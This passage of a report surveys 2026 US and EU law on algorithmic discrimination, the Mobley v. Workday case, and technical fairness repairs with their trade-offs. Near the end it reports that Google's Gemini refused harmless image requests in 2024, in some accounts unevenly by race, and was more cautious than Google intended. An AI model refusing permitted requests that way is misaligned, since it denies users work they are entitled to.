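The first change would have the largest effect on hiring software. The office treats aptitude tests as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. A vendor could probably meet that standard with a plausible explanation of why a balloon game measures something useful, even without data on how well employees who passed it do their jobs.

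The FTC followed on August 7, 2026, with the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, in which it promises to bring no more disparate-impact cases of any kind. It gives two reasons and considers either sufficient. The first is that Congress never gave it the power, since the FTC Act bans "unfair" practices but does not mention discrimination, list any protected groups or explain when a disparity is justified. The second is that disparate-impact liability is harmful because it pushes businesses towards decisions based on race.

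The first of these reasons rules out a legal theory that might have applied to the Staples prices. From 2022 the FTC had argued that discrimination could be an unfair practice in almost any part of the economy. It used this argument against several car dealers, but they settled, so no court ruled on it. US federal employment, housing and credit laws do not cover the ordinary price of a stapler, and they do not treat income as a protected attribute. European law is broader in this respect because it bans unjustified indirect discrimination, its term for disparate impact, by ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, though a gap between rich and poor customers would not be enough to violate it.

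### Does the law force employers to balance by race?

The agencies' strongest point is that considering race to remove a disparity is sometimes the safest response to it. An employer can defend a practice as a business necessity, but may not know whether a court will accept that defence until after an expensive trial. The FTC adds that almost every practice affects some group differently, so officials can choose whom to pursue.

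A large enough sample will nearly always reveal tiny differences between groups, but far fewer differences remain once an analyst applies the four-fifths rule and tests for chance. In the pymetrics study, about nine in ten positions had no adverse impact on Black applicants, though hiring tools whose vendors don't try to avoid it may do worse.

The FTC also criticises guessing race from surnames and addresses, citing high error rates for minorities. Xin and colleagues' study of car insurance supports this criticism, but the gap in premiums only shrank, and did not disappear, when they used reported race instead. Poor data are a reason to collect better data or report a range, but they don't show that the disparities are imaginary.

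Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, two law professors, replied to the Justice Department in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the department mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. The three steps partly support their argument, because a disparity alone does not make an employer liable, and an employer with good evidence for its test may keep using it even if the disparity remains.

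The FTC believes that cases about intent are enough, since judges are experienced at spotting a neutral rule that hides a discriminatory motive. The attorneys general reply that testing for effects exposes motives that would otherwise stay hidden, and also removes needless barriers that nobody intended. Their second point is particularly convincing for machine learning, because a model trained on past employees may select proxies for race even when nobody had a discriminatory motive for a judge to discover.

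Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion can also complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing avoids creating unfavorable records, but it could still lose a private lawsuit over a disparity it hadn't checked for.

### What remains of disparate-impact law

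Title VII has not changed. The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, and is not a court ruling or a new statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Rejected applicants can still sue. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect defendants to use the department's arguments in future cases, so the courts may eventually narrow the law. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its guidelines, which would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule but leave the statutory test in place.

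Lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and to state lending laws. Two sets of plaintiffs have challenged the credit rule in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed the second suit on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawyers argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new and disguised forms in financial products that use AI. The suit also challenges changes that restrict special loan programmes for disadvantaged groups and narrow a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

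The 14 attorneys general say that presidents and agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that their states will keep enforcing rules against unjustified disparate impact. Some states are adding new rules. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

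New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the court agrees, states will be less able to replace the federal enforcement that has ended.

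### The case against Workday

The most closely watched private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, including tools that compare applicants with job postings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that they were automatic. He sued in February 2023, and others have since joined him.

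Workday is a vendor, and its customers do the hiring, so the court first had to decide whether Workday could be sued. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge found that Workday was not an employment agency but could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed over the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), so the case now depends mostly on disparate-impact law.

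The plaintiffs won two more early rulings in the summer of 2026. In June, the judge allowed claims under California's employment law, even for people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is. In July, the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law.

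Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a digest of the case, reports a ruling, however, that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it. A company can therefore measure its own disparities under its lawyers' supervision and keep the results from the people suing it.

The next dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10, and the judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's main arguments:

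- Two different companies built the three challenged features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages.
- Applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

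The last argument is weaker than it looks, because most people would be rejected with or without AI. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, which is roughly one offer for every 13 applications. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of different groups with the feature on and off. For the same reason, Mobley's 100 rejections can't prove discrimination either.

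Workday's demand to judge each job separately is statistically sound, because in the pymetrics study disparities varied widely between jobs and pooling the data hid them. But one rejected applicant would struggle to obtain the records of everyone who applied for the same job, or to pay an expert to analyse them. If the court requires separate cases, many disparities that an auditor could find may never reach a judge.

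### Unequal error rates

Disparate-impact law can reach some unequal errors. Courts sometimes compare only qualified applicants, and the selection rate is then the share of qualified people who are selected, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. A program that misses a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men would therefore show a disparity in selection rates. Under the EEOC's hiring guidelines, which the agency plans to withdraw, a test may also be unfair if one group scores lower without doing the job worse.

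This doesn't help much in medicine. The software in the earlier clinic example missed far more ill women than ill men but flagged both sexes equally often, so there is no gap in selection rates. Some newer rules deal with software more directly:

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Must anyone compare error rates between groups? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring audit law | Employers and employment agencies using automated tools | Publish a yearly audit of selection or scoring rates | No | July 2023 |
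| US health-care nondiscrimination rule | Health providers and insurers with federal health funding | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from certain tools | No | May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly developers | Check data for bias and document accuracy | Yes, where relevant, but with no maximum gap | December 2027 or August 2028 |

New York's scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio from each group's selection or scoring rate, without needing to know who was qualified. An employer using the equal-errors program described earlier would have to publish a ratio of 0.53, while one using an equal-selection program could publish a ratio of 1 even though the program's error rates are unequal. The law sets no minimum ratio, so neither result would stop an employer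 from using the program. Employers that ignore the law risk penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective.

The health-care rule, which implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, forbids discrimination through any tool that supports decisions about patients, from a paper flowchart to a neural network. Since May 1, 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

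That second duty does not cover most of the medical systems described earlier. The tool that predicted healthcare costs did not use race, the chest X-ray networks received only images, and an oximeter has no input for race. The general ban could still apply to them, but a hospital has no specific duty to look for their errors. Executive Order 14281 also applies to the health department, which enforces the rule, so federal action over unintentional errors seems unlikely for now.

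The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating unequal error rates. It classes software used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices as high-risk. Developers of these systems must use data that sufficiently represent the people the system will be used on, and must check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Their technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. In limited circumstances, the Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which helps with missing records.

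EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once the duties apply, a developer could document that its software misses twice as many ill women as ill men and still argue that its accuracy is "appropriate", the word the Act uses. A regulator or a hospital could at least question the documented difference.

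### Offensive labels and stereotypes

Very little law applies to the gorilla label. The main American discrimination laws did not apply because Google Photos did not refuse Jacky Alciné a job, a loan or a home. A photo tagger is not normally a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. A general American ban on demeaning outputs would also face First Amendment challenges, because the amendment protects much offensive speech.

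The exceptions concern content connected with a regulated decision. The Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that express a preference for a race or religion. If a language model wrote an advertisement saying that a flat would suit a Christian couple, the landlord who published it could be liable. Lenders may not make statements that they know, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected attribute. The CFPB's new rule narrows this ban but explicitly covers photographs and videos, so a lender's AI-generated advertisements could break it. Harassment law might also apply if an employer's software repeatedly insulted its Black staff.

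Federal policy now focuses more on stopping states from requiring companies to change their AI outputs. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its users if it alters an accurate answer to avoid a disparity. The FTC's August statement on disparate impact does not itself override any state law.

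The theory is somewhat persuasive for accurate stereotypes, such as search results that show mostly female nurses. It does not justify protecting false outputs, such as the gorilla label or Stable Diffusion's almost entirely male judges. Predictions are harder to classify. The hospital tool's scores forecast cost accurately but were misleading as measures of illness, so whether changing them would make them less truthful depends on what the hospital tells people the scores mean.

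## How each problem is repaired, and what the repair does to the others

A developer who finds one of the three problems can change the training data, the model or the way a company uses the model's output. Any of these changes can also affect the other two problems, sometimes for the worse.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Training usually involves chance. The program may start from random settings, shuffle the examples or leave some out, so running it twice gives two different models. The two models are often equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls predictive multiplicity.

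Suppose an employer tests two models on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with 500 qualified people in group A and 400 in group B. Each model makes 200 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified but rejected | 40 | 60 |
| Group A, unqualified but selected | 60 | 40 |
| Group B, qualified but rejected | 80 | 40 |
| Group B, unqualified but selected | 20 | 60 |
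| Selection rate, group A | 52% | 48% |
| Selection rate, group B | 34% | 42% |
| Impact ratio | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Model 1 fails the four-fifths rule and Model 2 passes it, with no loss of accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative almost always exists. Unless a model is already as accurate as its inputs allow, some other model will be about as accurate and make different mistakes. A company is unlikely to have found the one with the smallest disparity by luck. A less discriminatory alternative can decide a disparate-impact case in court.

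Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe how a company could search for one:

1. It decides in advance how accurate a model must be to meet its business needs.
2. It trains models repeatedly with different random choices and discards any that are not accurate enough.
3. It measures the gap in selection rates for each remaining model and keeps the model with the smallest gap.
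4. It stops when the expected benefit of training one more model is less than the cost.

If training a model costs $500 and the company values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, it should stop training new models when another one would reduce the gap by less than 0.05 points on average. The company can't know this average, so Hays and colleagues devised a way to calculate an upper limit on it, which the company could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases, the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models.

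This is a good answer to critics in the financial industry who object that a search could go on forever, but it covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. If every run uses the same balloon game, every model may disadvantage the same group. The vendor pymetrics already adjusted its models to avoid adverse impact, and dozens of positions still showed adverse impact. Chance also partly explains why one model has the smallest gap in testing, so that model's gap will usually be larger among new applicants.

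Regulators have not settled how much a company must spend on a less discriminatory alternative. According to Hays and colleagues, the US housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that an alternative cannot be rejected just because it costs somewhat more. In January 2025, according to CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), examiners directed lenders to consider alternative models generated by automated testing. The bureau has since dropped disparate impact from its credit rule, so lenders now have less reason to search for such models.

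In the example, switching to Model 2 also makes the error rates more even. Model 1 rejects 8% of qualified people in group A and 20% in group B, while Model 2 rejects 12% and 10%. The gap narrows because Model 1 was rejecting too many qualified people in group B. If a model's error rates are already equal and the base rates differ, closing the gap in selection rates has to make the error rates unequal. Even when the repair makes error rates more even, as it does here, Model 2 rejects 20 more qualified people from group A, who could fairly complain that they were rejected because of a random number.

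### Better data and labels

Collecting more examples from a poorly served group is the least controversial repair for unequal errors, because nobody else has to get worse predictions. It can also reduce offensive labels that result from a shortage of photographs.

Than argues that even perfectly clean data cannot guarantee equal errors, because rare groups are still harder to learn about from a limited sample. The argument is reasonable, but the theorem behind it allows equal errors. It shows that in the worst case the ratio between two groups' errors averages at least 1/4, and equal errors would give a ratio of 1.

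More examples don't help if their labels are wrong. For the hospital tool that predicted cost, a better label reduced both the unequal errors and the gap in who qualified for extra care.

One shortcut is to resample the data, deleting or repeating records until each group has the same success rate. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Fairness*, using records from an earlier experiment on age discrimination in which researchers sent 40,208 invented applications to 13,371 American job openings. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. The applications were otherwise comparable, so the callback rates should have been the same.

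Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers. As a repair, they randomly deleted older applicants who had received no callback, until the two age groups had equal callback rates in the training data. They then compared false positive rates, meaning how often a model selected applicants who had received no callback.

The result depended on which records the researchers used for the comparison. In the original records, the employers' decisions count as correct, including the discriminatory ones. The researchers therefore also made a corrected version of the test data by changing the decisions that age seemed to have influenced most.

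| Training data | Test data | Younger applicants' false positive rate minus older applicants' |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 points |
| Resampled | Corrected | +4.2 points |
| Corrected | Corrected | +1.7 points |

These figures are for a random forest. Resampling seems to have more than closed the gap when the model is judged by the original records, since it slightly favours older people. But the same kind of model still favours younger people when judged by the corrected records. For a neural network, the remaining gap was 9.5 points, the source of the study's headline figure of about 10%.

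Resampling fails here because it changes how many older people have each label without changing anyone's label. If an employer rejected an applicant for being 65, resampling either removes that applicant from the data or keeps them as an example of an unsuitable candidate.

Training on corrected decisions reduced the gap by 60% compared with resampling, and the model's ability to rank applicants fell by about one point on a 100-point scale. However, the test favours this method because Sariola and colleagues corrected the training and test data in the same way. The models were also poor at predicting callbacks, scoring less than 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The printed procedure may also contain a mistake, because it changes the decisions for older applicants whose age seems to have mattered least, rather than most, as described in the text.

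Most employers could not copy this repair directly. The researchers had designed the applications so that the two age groups should have equal callback rates, but an employer with real applicants doesn't know what the rates would have been without discrimination.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change the score at which it flags someone. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 people in each group are ill. The model's scores are less informative for women, so the clinic considers flagging them at a lower score.

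| | Men | Women, same threshold | Women, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill but missed | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Healthy but flagged | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 | 120 of 900 |
| Total flagged | 100 | 70 | 200 |

The lower threshold finds 30 more ill women and sends 100 more healthy women for unnecessary tests, which is probably worth it for a serious disease. But women have six times as many false alarms as men, and the software flags them twice as often, so equalising one error rate has created gaps in the other error rate and in the selection rate. An American employer could not use this repair in hiring, because the law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex.

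Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a popular post-processing program, which adjusts a model's outputs after training by choosing thresholds for each group. Narla ran eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two of the evaluations use the same law-school data. In each, Narla tried two or three kinds of model and measured the gap in selection rates between the most and least selected groups before and after the repair.

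| Gap before the repair | Cases | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 percentage points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Under 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The five failures in the top row are less serious than they look. Four of them depended on tiny groups, such as the one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data, and disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people. The fifth disappeared when the program chose its thresholds using records the model had not learned from. The harm in the bottom row was also small, with the gap growing from 0.9 to 3.1 points in the worst case. A developer whose model is already nearly fair still has little to gain from this repair.

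The loss of accuracy was unpredictable. On the law-school data, three models reduced the gap by 96% or 97%, but one lost 1 point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15 and 16.

A lending example shows how a good ratio can hide a bad result. Before the repair, one model predicted that the poorest quarter of borrowers would default 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. But the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% defaulted. A lender that relied on these predictions would turn away many reliable borrowers, rich and poor. Some of this rise may have occurred because the program also switched to a different measure of accuracy when it set the thresholds. Narla did not separate the two effects.

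Narla also tested thresholds for equal error rates, but in separate runs, so the results don't show how much equalising either selection rates or error rates disturbed the other.

### Making one group worse off

The clinic could also equalise false alarms. Neither threshold for women matches the men's results, so the men's results would have to change. The clinic could change them by flagging another 100 healthy men at random. Men and women would then have the same selection rate and the same error rates, so the software would pass both tests. The men would have 100 more unnecessary appointments, and no woman would be better off.

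Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean closing a gap between groups by making results worse for the better-off group. In their example, software for predicting lung cancer misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. A developer can find more of these cases by treating Black patients as high risk when the prediction is uncertain, until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the only way to close it is to miss more cancers in white patients.

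No developer would choose this deliberately, but fairness software can do it automatically. It typically searches for the most accurate model that has equal rates. Reversing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, because the prediction was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. The way to equalize rates with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to reverse some uncertain predictions in both groups, which helps the group with worse results and harms the group with better ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both.

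Fairness reports often give only the size of the gap between groups, so a fall from 30 points to 5 looks the same whether the software improved for one group or got worse for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard instead, for example that the software must find at least 80% of ill patients in every group. Making the software worse for one group does not help a developer meet that standard.

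This seems right for medicine, where one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another. It is less helpful when the number of places is fixed. If an employer with ten jobs to fill hires more women, it has to hire fewer men.

Newer evidence suggests that levelling down can be severe. In simulated audits using US census data, Tomar found that thresholds for equalized odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy. On a measure that gives equal weight to correct positive and correct negative predictions, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. A careful developer would reject most of these repairs, though, because only 1.7% of those that narrowed a gap by race or sex kept accuracy within one point of the original.

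Levelling down has also happened in a system that millions of people use. Meta's advertising software can show a housing advertisement mostly to one race or sex even if the advertiser chose a balanced audience. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to fix this. Its new system compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to make the two groups more alike.

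For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues bought pairs of identical advertisements, one delivered with the new system and one without. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the mismatch between the two audiences was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But across all 36 pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. The researchers looked more closely at six pairs for a hair product, and in four of them the system showed the advertisement less to both groups being compared.

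They had to estimate the correct racial mix from the repaired advertisements themselves, which probably makes the repair look somewhat more successful than it was. The loss of reach doesn't depend on that estimate. It seems to have been avoidable, because an alternative that split the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

A more basic flaw in the settlement's measure is that it counts views instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced.

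### Acting only on confident predictions

A system can also decline to decide when it is unsure. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this for their hospital model, whose errors grew with patients' age mainly among low-confidence predictions. An insurer that personalised premiums only when the model's confidence was high would do so for about half of the patients in their data.

The other half would presumably pay a standard price, and older people would be overrepresented in that half because the model is less confident about them. This could help older patients who would otherwise have paid too much, but a healthy older patient could miss a discount that a healthy younger one gets. The repair makes errors more even among the people whose prices the model sets, but it may create a new disparity in who those people are. Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing for this disparity. They also suggest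 a gentler version, in which the insurer makes price increases smaller when the model is less confident.

Abstaining works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In 2021, Erik Jones and colleagues tested abstaining on five image and text datasets and found that it could improve average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the models abstained more often. This can happen when a model relies on a misleading association. If a chest X-ray model has learned that young people are nearly always healthy, it may classify ill young patients as healthy with high confidence, and abstaining will not remove those mistakes.

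### Removing offensive labels and stereotypes

The quickest repair for an offensive label is to block it, as Google did with "gorilla". Blocking doesn't change the model, so its recognition errors remain. Suppose a tagger gives a photograph of a Black woman a 60% probability of "gorilla", 25% of "chimpanzee" and 15% of "person". If the developer blocks only "gorilla", the tagger will label her "chimpanzee". This may be why Google also turned off the labels for monkeys and other apes.

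Developers can also filter offensive material out of the training data. Filtering can't remove stereotypes that come from inoffensive text, and the filter may be biased. In 2022, OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The word "woman" became 14% less common in the captions and "man" only 6% less common, so the data would have contained fewer women relative to men. To compensate, OpenAI weighted the remaining pictures differently.

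Filtering text can directly cause unequal errors. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that filtering a large collection of web pages with a list of banned words had removed about 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with 6% of those in white-aligned English. The same year, Albert Xu and colleagues found that several methods of making language models less offensive also made them worse at handling African American English. A filter meant to protect Black users from insults can therefore make a model work less well for them.

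A more technical approach edits the model's internal representations. Language software stores each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated a "gender direction" *g*, of length 1, from pairs such as "he" and "she". They then removed that direction from the vector *w* of any word that should be neutral:

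w′ = w − (w · g)g

If *g* is (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), the new vector is (0, 0.8). "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he".

But "nurse" may still be close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which originally had a similar link to women. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that most of the stereotype remained in the data after the repair, although the usual test no longer detected it. They took the 1,000 words that had been most strongly linked to men or women. After the repair, a simple program could still sort these words into two clusters that matched their original gender link 92.5% of the time, down from 99.9%.

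Similar editing has worked better for decisions. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models choose job applicants to interview, using prompts with realistic details about the employer. The models favoured Black and female applicants, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. In the open models, whose internals could be edited, removing the directions for race and sex reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points. This edit stops a model from reacting to a name, but it can't equalise outcomes if the groups have different work histories. In medicine, it could make errors more unequal, just as deleting sex from the data can.

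Most chatbots also go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts their choices:

probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. If raters consistently reject racist answers, those answers become rare.

Raters see only one pair of answers at a time, so they can't easily catch stereotypes that appear only across many answers. One story about a male engineer is unobjectionable, but a set of 1,000 stories about engineers is stereotyped if 990 of them feature men. The raters' limited view may partly explain why the hidden stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found survived training on their ratings.

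### Google's 2024 image generator

Image generators exaggerate stereotypes, so developers have tried to make the output more varied. In 2022, OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 to show a wider range of people when a request didn't specify race or sex. Google did something similar with its Gemini chatbot, and in February 2024 the results caused a scandal. When users asked for a German soldier from 1943, Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Users also complained that it refused to show white people, while accepting the same requests for other groups.

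Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company's efforts to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also said the model had become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. The company restored the feature for some paying customers in August.

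Google did not publish its exact method, but suppose only 3% of the judges an image generator draws are women. A rule that asks for a woman half the time would make those pictures more accurate, but it would make pictures of medieval popes less accurate. A developer therefore has to distinguish requests that leave open who should appear from those that already determine it, and many requests are somewhere in between.

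The Gemini episode shows that repairing one problem can cause another. Some of the new pictures were offensive because they showed people from groups the Nazis persecuted wearing Nazi uniforms. If users' accounts of the refusals are right, Gemini also worked less well for people who wanted pictures of white families, which is an unequal error rate. The evidence comes mostly from screenshots, so nobody outside Google knows how often either happened. The episode doesn't show that correcting stereotypes is a mistake, since the uncorrected pictures of judges were also false.

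### The repairs compared

Some of the effects in this table follow from arithmetic, while others rest on one or two studies.

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Effect on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a less discriminatory model | Disparate impact | Can make errors more even, but makes them less even if they were already equal and base rates differ. No known effect on offensive labels. |
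| Resampling the training data | Disparate impact | Can leave unequal errors in place while making them look fixed. No known effect on offensive labels. |
| Adjusting advertising bids | Disparate impact | No known effect on errors or on what the advertisements say, but fewer people see them. |
| More examples | Unequal errors | Can reduce insulting mistakes. Outcomes may still differ. |
| A better label | Unequal errors | Narrowed the gap in outcomes for the hospital tool. No known effect on offensive labels. |
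| Separate thresholds for equal error rates | Unequal errors | Can widen the gap in selection rates. No effect on the meaning of a label. |
| Acting only on confident predictions | Unequal errors | May create a gap in who gets a decision. Doesn't stop an insulting label that the model is confident about. |
| Blocking labels | Unwarranted associations | Leaves recognition errors in place. Little effect on decisions. |
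| Filtering training data | Unwarranted associations | Can increase errors for groups whose language or pictures the filter removes. Effect on decisions unclear. |
| Editing internal representations | Unwarranted associations | Reduced gaps in simulated hiring decisions. Could increase errors where group differences are medically relevant. |
| Preference training | Unwarranted associations | Can leave hidden stereotypes that affect decisions. May lead to refusals that affect some groups more. |
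| Making generated pictures more varied | Unwarranted associations | Produced false historical pictures and, by users' accounts, unequal refusals. No known effect on decisions. |
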